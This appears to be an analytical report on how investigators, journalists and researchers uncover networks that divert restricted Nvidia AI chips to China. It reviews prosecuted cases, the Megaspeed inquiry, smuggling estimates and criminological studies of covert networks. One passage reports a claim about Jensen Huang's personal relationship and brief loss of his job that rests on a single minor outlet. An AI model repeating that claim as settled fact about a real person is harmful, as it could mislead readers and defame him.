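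Singapore's case started with an anonymous tip-off, according to K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The charge was fraud because Singapore does not enforce American export rules as such. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 H100s to a scheme involving the cloud company Aperia and about 5,600 to Li Ming, one of the accused, for some $390 million in total.

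The first clue is harder to find for the remaining rings. Agents arrested four people in November 2025 over Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Janford allegedly helped send 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips, so it knew about the ring by then, but prosecutors have not revealed how.

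Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026) over exports from 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026). The paperwork looked valid when the goods left because it named destinations in Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time.

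Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges on 24 August 2026. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine accused include one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. Prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China.

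Officials have good reasons not to reveal what first led them to a ring, since doing so could identify an informant or show other rings which part of an export filing to fake more carefully.

| Front company or defendants | Declared buyer | Value | Ties on public record beforehand | What first exposed the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas (guilty pleas) | False recipients | At least $160 million, including attempts | At most, Hsu | Not disclosed |
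| Gong and Yuan, Operation Gatekeeper (charged) | Customers in the US or in countries that needed no licence | Not given separately | Yuan's company had a parent in Beijing | Not disclosed; agents detained goods before the arrests |
| Janford Realtor, Florida (charged) | Not named; false destination | Over $3.89 million in payments from China | At most, Ho and Li, the owners | Not disclosed |
| ALX Solutions, California (charged) | Singapore company absent from its address | Tens of millions of dollars | Geng and Yang, as officers | Not disclosed; evidence includes an officer's check and export records |
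| Company-1 and Super Micro insiders (one guilty plea) | Company-1 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | None known | Unclear; BIS hold and inspection came before the charges |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (charged) | Two Thai companies | First order $170 million, never completed | None known to the Thai companies | Doubts of the seller and the chip maker |
| Earthmade Computer, California (charged) | Recipients in Malaysia or Singapore | Over $300 million | At most, Lui | Unclear |
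| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore (charged) | Companies posing as end users | About $390 million | None known | Anonymous tip-off |
| Nine defendants in Taiwan (charged) | Unclear | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Some worked for Nvidia or Super Micro | Unclear |

The sums are not comparable. Hao Global's includes chips that were never exported, Janford's is money received, and Super Micro's larger figure is everything Company-1 bought. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four of the US cases to about $974 million, but that total mixes the value of goods with payments and leaves out most of Company-1's purchases.

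### Would company records have shown them earlier?

An analyst with a company register and no suspect would probably have missed every one of these rings. A shared director has to connect at least two companies, but Hao Global, Janford, ALX and Earthmade each appear in the charges as a single company with a few people behind it. PC Gamer described ALX as a three-person company, with Geng in charge of finances and Yang as secretary. In a network, ALX would be one company with three ties and no other connections, like many honest small firms.

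Janford is a possible exception. Its owners also placed orders through a second, unnamed American company, according to Fortune (2025). If one owner was a director of both companies, the register would have linked the two chip buyers, but nobody outside the investigation can check this without the second company's name.

Family ties would have helped even less. Prosecutors mentioned none when they announced the Hao Global, Janford, ALX, Super Micro or Thai charges. The only address that mattered was that of ALX's customer in Singapore, and it was suspicious because the company wasn't there. Investigators could learn that by visiting the address or searching for that one company, without analyzing a network.

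Two of the cases did involve a known tie to a company in China. Yuan worked for the American subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing, and a basic ownership check should have found that tie. But the check would find the same kind of tie for every lawful American subsidiary of a Chinese company, and prosecutors accuse Yuan of arranging inspections and storage, while straw purchasers and intermediaries obtained the chips. Zheng's company was in China too, but the only connection the seller could see between him and the Thai buyer was an email. A search of Thailand's company register would have found him only if he had been a director or shareholder of the buyer, and he didn't need to be either because Thai companies were the named purchasers.

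Company-1 would have been the hardest to pick out. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as a Bangkok-based firm with a key part in Thailand's national AI effort, and cites sources who said that US officials suspected it of supplying several Chinese customers, including Alibaba. If that is right, the front company in the largest case looked like a better customer than most. The important ties were among its executives, Liaw, Chang and a changing group of brokers, and these people used encrypted messages.

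Registers would have been more useful for checking companies one at a time. ALX was founded shortly after the United States began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly exported. Janford was a realtor in name but bought graphics processors. Dennis reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney whose office prosecuted Hao Global, called the company a shell with "virtually no assets". A different kind of check would have worked on Company-1, which, according to the indictment, had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying.

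These facts are suspicious only alongside the order. Many companies opened in late 2022, and many have names that no longer fit their business, but a new firm or an estate agency ordering millions of dollars' worth of chips stands out. A journalist or academic working only from registers can see these facts but not the orders, which are more useful for finding an unknown ring.

Ties become much more valuable once there is a suspect, and the best ones in these cases involved goods and money. For example, another exporter that used ALX's freight forwarders and was paid by the same Hong Kong companies would deserve a close look even if it had no director in common with ALX. The charges connect Gong and Yuan through a Hong Kong logistics company whose employees allegedly conspired with both men. Investigators can follow such ties with export filings, bank records and seized phones. To prove diversion,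 prosecutors also had false papers and, in the Super Micro case, a recording of a man peeling off serial numbers.

The table is weaker evidence against link analysis than it may seem. Prosecutors write charges to establish an offence, so they have no reason to list a harmless-looking directorship that played no part in it. Agents may also have found Hao Global or Janford by searching for links and not disclosed it. The first clue is reasonably clear in only two of the table's cases, the Thai orders and the Singapore tip-off. Neither clue came from a company register, although the seller in the Thai case did react to a link, that a man on the buyer's side of the email had a company in China.

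### The rings that nobody caught

The larger difficulty is selection bias. Prosecuted rings are not a random sample of all rings, and whatever got them caught may be what an analyst wants to measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 rings are operating and that half of them carelessly leave a visible tie between the front company and its Chinese customer. Officials catch and prosecute 20 of the 50 careless rings and 2 of the 50 careful ones. A method that flags every ring with a visible tie would have flagged 20 of the 22 prosecuted rings, a recall of 91 per cent, but its recall among all 100 rings would be only 50 per cent.

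Some of the accused look careless. English allegedly exposed his own partner in an email, Hsu's company carried his middle name, and Sun handled the stickers in front of a camera. Even so, these rings left few ties in public registers, and more careful ones might leave even fewer.

But the bias could run the other way. A single front company was enough for Hao Global or Earthmade while their orders lasted. A ring trying to operate for years may need to replace its front companies regularly, and each new one requires a director, an address and someone to do the paperwork. Such a ring could deceive sellers better than any ring in the table and still leave more overlaps in a register. We can't tell from the prosecuted cases which effect is larger.

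The table probably also under-represents rings whose members American prosecutors could not easily reach, and rings that changed their routes after the first arrests. Four of the front companies in the table were American, and the United States publishes very little about who owns its companies. A ring that bought from a reseller in Malaysia through a company in Hong Kong would leave traces in registers that disclose more, but an American prosecutor would need foreign help to arrest anyone.

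In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much smuggling the known cases leave out. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, discounts them for accusations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales them up for undetected cases. Its median is about 530,000. The second draws on journalists' interviews with sellers of smuggled chips in China. It multiplies the likely number of vendors by the likely volume each one handles, adds an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors, and gives about 700,000.

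Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are roughly similar in size. Their agreement adds only limited support, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI modelled its vendor calculation on the Center's method.

The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that is publicly known. Epoch AI's main text gives a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 10 to 80, while a footnote gives a median of 24.5 per cent and a range from 10 to 60. A detection rate of 10 per cent implies ten diverted chips in total for every known one, a rate of 60 per cent implies about 1.7, and a rate of 80 per cent implies 1.25.

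No one has measured this rate. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent. It expects more detection than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That reasoning is plausible for a company like ALX, which left a long trail of export filings, but less convincing for a front company that places one order and disappears.

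The Super Micro case accounts for about half of the known total, and press reports about the importer Megaspeed for roughly another two-fifths. The other cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about a tenth. They include two brokers known from press reports as William and Mike, with 2,400 and 4,800 chips, each more than reached China through Hao Global. One order William was arranging was so large that Nvidia required its staff to inspect the site and make sure the equipment was properly installed.

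Because so few cases make up so much of the total, the share of chips detected can differ greatly from the share of rings detected. If two rings moved 100,000 chips each and eighteen moved 5,000 each, officials who caught one large ring and one small one would have found 36 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the rings. Epoch AI estimated the share of chips detected. An investigator searching company records for front companies needs the share of rings detected, which could be much lower.

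## What investigators have found in company records

Prosecutors had little need of company registers because they had export filings and seized phones. Journalists and researchers have neither, so they work from company records, customs data and visits to the addresses listed in them. Their best-documented chip case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating it, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of charges as of 24 November.

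### Searches that began with the chips

For *Covert Compute*, its report of 9 September 2026, C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data for products as well as people. The report describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely reach Chinese end users".

One pathway runs through Chinese universities and research institutes. Analysts reviewed procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11,942,350 renminbi or about $1.7 million. Buyers often include a few processors in a large order covering many products and vendors, according to C4ADS's accompanying fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. Regional resellers with no licence to sell Nvidia products often handle the sale.

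The analysts used ownership records only after they had a contract. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100 chips from the supplier Unigroup Guoxin. Corporate records indicated that Unigroup Guoxin was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with state links. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

These contracts are good evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China but weaker evidence of diversion, because they do not show when or how the chips entered the country. The A100 has needed a licence only since October 2022, so some of the chips could be old stock. Of the fact sheet's four examples, only the A100 purchase is an awarded contract for a named AI chip. The others are networking and storage equipment, a facial recognition server, and a tender that had not yet led to a contract.

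For the second pathway, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. This is stronger evidence because these trade records list both the goods and their destination. But a ring that declared its servers as something else would not appear in them.

At about $30,000 a chip, the average price in the university contracts, the 50 shipments come to roughly 440 chips. Together the two searches found about 500 chips, less than a tenth of one per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China through 2025. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Still, both searches found buyers or shipments without starting from a suspect. In 2024 C4ADS had already helped American reporters identify 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities that bought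 restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began.

*Covert Compute* lists "opaque corporate ownership structures" as its third pathway, although chips do not physically move through them. Its example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, made a stronger claim in the headline, which connected the importer to a network "funneling" restricted chips into China. The ownership records support only the weaker claim in the summary of *Covert Compute*.

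### Megaspeed's owners and directors

Megaspeed started as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). The sequence of owners comes from AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which draws on business filings, and Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg investigation.

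| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 7Road International incorporated in Singapore |
| March 2023 | Name changed to Megaspeed International, five months after the first US chip controls |
| 2023 | 7Road sells the company to Huang Le Ltd, in the British Virgin Islands, controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata incorporated in Singapore; Tan Yong Peng becomes its director on the 31st |
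| November 2023 | Huang Le Ltd sells Megaspeed to Tan's company; Tan becomes a director of Megaspeed; Huang's term as managing director ends |
| Four days after that sale | Megaspeed becomes an official Nvidia Cloud Partner |
| Early 2024 | Megaspeed sets up a subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in Malaysia |

Megaspeed and Swiftdata share a director, Tan, and a secretary, Ng Wei Shi Khloe, whose address Swiftdata also uses. A shared director is normal when one company owns the other. The shared secretary and address may mean only that Tan bought an ordinary company-administration package, since a New York Times reporter who visited Swiftdata's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. The dates are more significant, because Megaspeed changed hands twice in one year and gained its status with Nvidia within a week of the second sale.

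Tan's other companies yielded almost no leads. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, found that he had started his first two businesses in 1996 and that most of his companies had since closed. Monster Investment, another company he owns, listed a co-working space in Singapore as its address, but the receptionist there had no record of the company. A relative believed that Tan lived in China. Cheong and Lim spell his name Tan Yong Pong and add that he goes by James, while AsiaOne spells it Tan Yong Peng, so a program that required exact matches could easily treat him as three people.

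Huang Le was the more useful lead. With the help of two commercial databases and C4ADS, The New York Times found that before joining Megaspeed she had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road and was linked to state-backed companies. She therefore connects the old Chinese owner to the new company, just as E, the broker in the six-node example, connects Singapore to Shenzhen.

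The register was a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed, though. It stopped listing Huang as managing director in November 2023. About nineteen months later, in June 2025, American agents and Singaporean officials interviewed her as the company's chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Megaspeed has said she left in August 2025. Her power in the company is disputed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" there as she made out.

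Alice Huang's surname also shows the risk of inferring family ties from names. She and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are not related, but a program that matched surnames would connect them. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that they did have a relationship, and that Jensen Huang briefly lost his job over it in November 2026. Company registers would not have recorded that relationship.

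### Chips imported and chips found

The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips rests mainly on customs data and site visits. Malaysian import records, which The New York Times obtained through a trade data platform, list more than 200 shipments worth nearly $2 billion to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. One shipment, on 27 June 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with Nvidia's H800 chips. The importer's address on the shipping records was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

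Bloomberg later added Indonesian customs records and extended the period to November 2025. According to Thairath, the total came to at least $4.6 billion and around 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. About 86,000 chips were catalogued on site, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Another count made the gap look wider. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited the company's data centres, according to inventory details shared with US officials and reported on MEXC, although most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. This count can't cover the same chips as the catalogue of 86,000. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were other types, so the catalogue must include more than 18,000 Blackwells. It probably includes chips in storage or comes from a later visit. An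 Nvidia official said that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

A gap like this can have innocent causes. Chips can be in transit, in a building that nobody inspected, or waiting for a data centre to get enough power. A chip count based on customs records also depends on how well the importer described each server. Fifty thousand chips is a lot to lose in these ways, but the gap doesn't prove that any of them are in China.

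The clearest warning sign came in September 2024, when a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much the company was buying, and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. Some companies pass a check by showing the goods to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that US officials suspected some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

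Customs data also left it unclear how well Nvidia's own controls worked. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. The New York Times found that shipments had stopped by late July, but Bloomberg found a further $787 million of imports after the cut-off, as Stanciuc reports. Most of Nvidia's data centre chips reach buyers through partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, so Nvidia's refusal to sell would not necessarily stop a partner from selling chips it already had or cancel an order already on its way.

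Megaspeed's accounts may be the most neglected records in the case. In 2024 its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to the filings that AsiaOne cites. Yet its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities that year. A company that bought $3 billion of servers with its own cash to run a data centre would normally report far more. Supplier credit, leases, or treating the servers as stock for resale could each explain the difference. Neither the filings nor the press investigations have identified the source of the money, and whoever financed the servers may have more control over them than the registered shareholder.

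| Evidence | What it added about Megaspeed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Its origin in 7Road, two sales in 2023, Tan as owner through Swiftdata | Whether Tan holds the shares for somebody else |
| Filed accounts | Assets of $3 billion within a year, with little recorded investment | Who financed the hardware |
| Customs data | At least $4.6 billion in imports, and the main supplier | Where the chips went after import |
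| Site visits | Hardware in boxes, near-empty offices, about 86,000 chips catalogued | Where the others are |

### The replies and the inquiries

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and independently check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could answer more questions than another ownership chart would, provided that someone outside the company can compare it with the customs records.

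Nvidia told The New York Times in October 2025 that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. It said Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed that week and found "no evidence of diversion". Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed an order for months but did not explain why. According to the later government statement, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months by then.

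The Departments of Commerce and Justice say that Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion, rather than press reports about the company's ownership, turned up suspicious activity. The Justice Department took the lead on the criminal side after the interview with Huang in June 2025. On 13 October 2025, days after the New York Times article, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce to ask for an investigation of Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership". Commerce had by then been investigating the company for at least nine months.

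On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for all goods covered by the export rules. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny stresses that BIS did not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. Officials can list a company on this basis long before they have enough evidence to convict it.

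Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and the Thai Megaspeed company are among the additions that follow directly from the ownership records. Adding them extends a known case through link analysis, and it stops a listed buyer from ordering through its sister company, though not through a new one. Another addition, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed.

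### When the sale itself may be lawful

If Megaspeed is exactly what its filings describe, sellers needed no licence to ship to it in Malaysia at the time, and it could rent computing time to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, which Thairath names as a client. Epoch AI describes such rentals as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists. If the filings are accurate, having Chinese origins, Chinese customers and a director living in China would not in itself have broken any export rule.

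If 7Road, or another company headquartered in China, secretly remained Megaspeed's parent, the sales would have needed a licence even if every chip were still in Malaysia. Ownership evidence could then decide the case, but it would have to show that a Chinese parent controlled Megaspeed at the time of the sales. Megaspeed's history is not enough, because 7Road may really have sold it. An agreement under which Tan held the shares for someone else would be much better evidence, as would bank records showing who paid for them, but neither is in a public register.

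Who owned Megaspeed does not determine whether chips went to China. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) treats the two questions separately. He calls Megaspeed "nominally Singaporean" and treats its rentals to Chinese companies as established, but says only that it "may also have smuggled" chips.

The most striking Chinese tie in the Megaspeed records was an open one. According to Malaysian import records, most of the company's advanced chips came from Aivres, a California server company that the New York Times, citing a corporate database, describes as the US subsidiary of Inspur. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Asia Times points out that Aivres is not on the list, and legal experts told the New York Times that, as an American company, it could buy Nvidia chips freely. A search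 of Megaspeed's suppliers for links to listed parties would have flagged Aivres immediately, even though its sales to Megaspeed may have been legal.

The size of Inspur's stake in Aivres matters because of a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Under the rule, a company falls under the same restrictions as listed parties if they own at least 50 per cent of it. BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 2025. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that put Inspur's stake at 33 per cent, which on its own would fall short of the threshold. The database, however, calls Aivres a subsidiary, and if that is right, the rule might apply.

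CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that the Chinese government owns part of a Southeast Asian company that Nvidia counts among its "core strategic partners". It reports that the company also has connections to China's armed forces and does business with four Chinese organisations on US blacklists. CBS had reported on Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California the previous month. A seller should question such a partner closely. But part-ownership by a government doesn't establish where a company's ultimate parent is, and working with a blacklisted company is an export offence only if it involves controlled goods or technology without a licence.

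Evidence from the goods themselves avoids these arguments. In late November, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*. Finding a machine away from its known first destination shows that restricted chips moved on from there, which Megaspeed's ownership records cannot show. It also gives investigators a better seed, since they can start with the Malaysian buyer and look at its directors, other companies and freight agents.

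### The North Korean precedent

C4ADS had tried the method on an easier target, North Korea's illicit trade. For *In China's Shadow* (2016), written with the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, its analysts started with North Korean companies, ships and people already known to be involved and searched public records for others directly connected to them. They focused on Liaoning Hongxiang, a Chinese group based in the border city of Dandong, whose companies did more than $500 million in trade with North Korea between 2011 and 2015.

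Later in the month the report came out, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Hongxiang's head, Ma Xiaohong, and her main trading company, accusing them of using front companies to move dollars for a sanctioned North Korean bank. The government evidently didn't need the published report to find the group, since a judge had signed the criminal complaint on 3 August, several weeks before publication. The fact that both inquiries picked out the same group suggests the analysts chose their target well.

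*Risky Business* (2017) started from trade records instead, and counted 5,233 Chinese companies that had traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016. Among the few that mattered most, it singled out Dandong Dongyuan Industrial. It connected the company's owner, Sun Sidong, to the *Jie Shun*, a ship that Egypt had seized in 2016 with about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades on board. In November 2017, five months after the report, the US Treasury sanctioned Sun and the company, which is not the same as a conviction. The report may have helped, but the Treasury had its own sources.

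| Investigation | Starting point | What the links added |
|---|---|---|
| University contracts, 2026 | No suspect; restricted chips in procurement records | Parent companies of some buyers and suppliers |
| 50 shipments, 2026 | No suspect; restricted chips in trade data | Little; the shipments were the finding |
| Megaspeed, 2025–2026 | A seed: a company already under investigation | Its Chinese origins, Huang's role and the sister companies |
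| Hongxiang, 2016 | Seeds: North Korean parties known for illicit trade | A large Chinese trading group |
| Dandong Dongyuan, 2017 | A list of 5,233 traders, and a seized ship | A tie between one trader and the ship |

North Korea appears by name in customs records of its trade, so even the 2017 search began with a list of companies that were all dealing with the target. Chip investigators lack this advantage because a diversion ring exists to keep China off the paperwork, and its records list Malaysia or Thailand instead. The nearest equivalent would be a list of every company in Southeast Asia that imports restricted servers, ranked by value. Megaspeed would have come first on that list without anyone looking up a director, but a ring that split its purchases among a dozen small importers would have been near the bottom.

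## What drug, terror and trafficking networks look like in case files

The chip cases are too few and too recent to show what a typical diversion ring looks like. Criminologists have studied other covert networks for more than thirty years, mostly through case files, which contain an investigation's wiretap transcripts, surveillance logs and court papers. Their findings suggest who tends to organise a ring and why its members trust one another. One study also measured how much of a criminal group appeared in a company register.

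### From wiretap to network

Police tap some phones and follow some suspects. Prosecutors put the conversations that support their case in a file for a judge. A researcher then makes each person in the file a node and draws a tie between two people if the file records that they spoke or met. The network therefore depends on choices that police and prosecutors made for their own purposes. For example, a man whose phone was tapped will seem to have more ties than a man whom officers heard only when he called a tapped phone.

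The people and ties in a network also depend on which kind of contact it covers. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks Through Data Analysis* (Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues, 2020) builds two networks of the same Sicilian Mafia clans from a detention order that a court in Messina issued in 2007. One covers meetings that police observed and has 101 people and 256 ties. The other covers intercepted phone calls and has 100 people but only 124 ties. Only 47 people appear in both, so an analyst with one set of records would have missed about a third of the 154 people involved. Some of the 154 may not have been criminals, since a baker or a fruit seller can have ordinary reasons to talk to a clan member.

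### The hijackers, mapped afterwards

The best-known network of this kind shows the 19 men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002), Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped working relationships inside companies, drew it from newspaper reports and an indictment. He gave each tie one of three strengths, depending mostly on how much time the two men had spent together. The strongest ties joined men who had lived or trained together, and the weakest joined men linked only by a recorded payment or an occasional meeting.

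Krebs started with the ties the men had formed by living and learning together. Only 27 of the 171 possible pairs had one. The shortest path between two hijackers averaged 4.75 steps, which is long for a group of 19, and many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. Krebs thought this distance protected the group, because a captured member can't give away people he doesn't know. He quoted Osama bin Laden, who said on a videotape that "one group of people did not know the other group".

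The plotters still had to coordinate, and when Krebs added six ties from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas, the average path between plotters fell to 2.79 steps. These ties were dormant between meetings, and Krebs suggested that a covert network may be easiest to discover during its short periods of activity.

Krebs then added the hijackers' direct contacts, which brought the network to 37 people. Mohamed Atta, the ringleader, had the most ties, 15, but Nawaf Alhazmi ranked slightly above him on betweenness, by 0.334 to 0.318. Atta ranked first on both measures in another version of the analysis from the same year, which Steve Connor quoted in *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*. An investigator using betweenness to find the leader could therefore have picked either man. Krebs warned that one newly discovered conspirator or tie could change who ranked first.

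Krebs drew all of this after the attack. He began with 19 names that the authorities had made public within a week, and over the next month a new person or relationship seemed to turn up every day. Once investigators knew whom to look at, he wrote, they found the connections quickly. They were working outward from known members, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could have found the group beforehand. Plenty of harmless young men had also shared flats and gone to school together. Krebs thought it was much harder to map a network in time to prevent a crime, and he recommended finding possible suspects first and then seeing where their contacts overlapped.

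### Conspirators with respectable jobs

Price-fixing is closer to chip diversion in that the conspirators work for lawful companies. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly agreed on what to charge. Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* reports that the scheme involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines. According to Geis, in *White Collar Crime*, the defendants in court in Philadelphia in February 1961 included several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the two largest companies in the industry.

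Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed three of these conspiracies in 1993, in switchgear, transformers and turbines. Much of their evidence came from court documents and sworn testimony, in which witnesses described who had dealt with whom. Diviák (2019) summarizes their finding in a doctoral thesis, *Criminal networks*, as the conspirators' need for concealment overriding their need for efficiency.

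Their ties were conversations between employees of competing firms. Company filings don't record conversations, so an analyst working only from filings would have had no ties to trace. The alleged Super Micro ring also depended on insiders at a lawful company, and the strongest evidence against them came from messages and a camera.

### Efficiency against secrecy

The price-fixers wanted money but still put secrecy first, which fits poorly with the most influential theory of covert networks, set out by Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit in 2007. In this theory, every tie helps members work together but also gives the police another call to intercept and another person who might talk, so members have to trade efficiency against security.

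Morselli and his co-authors argued that the balance depends on what the group wants. Drug traffickers want to be paid soon and do another deal. They have little time between planning and action, so they communicate often and rely on a few well-connected coordinators. Terrorists may prepare one attack for years, so they can keep their ties few and spread out. The paper illustrated this argument with just one network of each kind.

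Diviák tested the argument by comparing 20 networks on four measures. Eleven sought profit, including a New York heroin network of 38 people that Mangai Natarajan had reconstructed, three Dutch sex-trafficking groups of 18 to 20 people, and several rings that dealt in drugs or stolen cars. The other nine were ideological, including al-Qaeda, the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah and supporters of Islamic State in Europe.

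| Measure | Prediction | Profit-seeking networks, average | Ideological networks, average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties per person | Higher for profit | 3.21 | 5.89 | Opposite |
| Centralisation: how unevenly the ties are spread | Higher for profit | 1.07 | 0.86 | As predicted |
| Clustering: how far one person's contacts also know each other, beyond chance | Higher for profit | 0.14 | 0.23 | Opposite |
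| Constraint: how little room there is for brokers | Higher for profit | 0.43 | 0.44 | No clear difference |

Centralisation here is the standard deviation of each person's number of ties divided by the average, so a high value means that a few people have many ties and most have few. It was the only measure that supported the theory (p = 0.04). That support is modest, because four independent tests have roughly a one in five chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 by luck.

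The result for ties per person is also less clear than it looks. The ideological networks were larger, with 50 people on average against 31, and people in a larger group have more potential contacts. Density adjusts for this by dividing ties per person by the number of other people in the network, but Diviák avoided it because it tends to fall as networks grow. Calculated from his figures, the median density is about 12 per cent for the profit-seeking networks and 11 per cent for the ideological ones. By either measure, the terrorists' networks were not clearly sparser than the traffickers'.

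The average number of ties per member varied widely among networks of the same kind. The 17 members of Jemaah Islamiyah had 7.4 ties each on average, while the 62 Islamic State supporters had 2.5. Members of the New York heroin network averaged 4.6 ties, and members of one of the Dutch trafficking groups averaged 1.9.

Other comparisons also suggest that a group's motive doesn't reliably predict its structure. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, found that a New York cocaine ring and the Madrid train bombers both had centralised networks, while a London youth gang and a group from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, were decentralised. The cocaine ring and the 'Ndrangheta group therefore had different structures, though both sought profit. Ünal (2018), in *Do terrorists make a difference in criminal networks?*, compared five drug networks in Turkey with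 five that had ties to the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, and found no systematic difference in structure. Drug traffickers also differ in how they weigh profit against safety, according to Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*.

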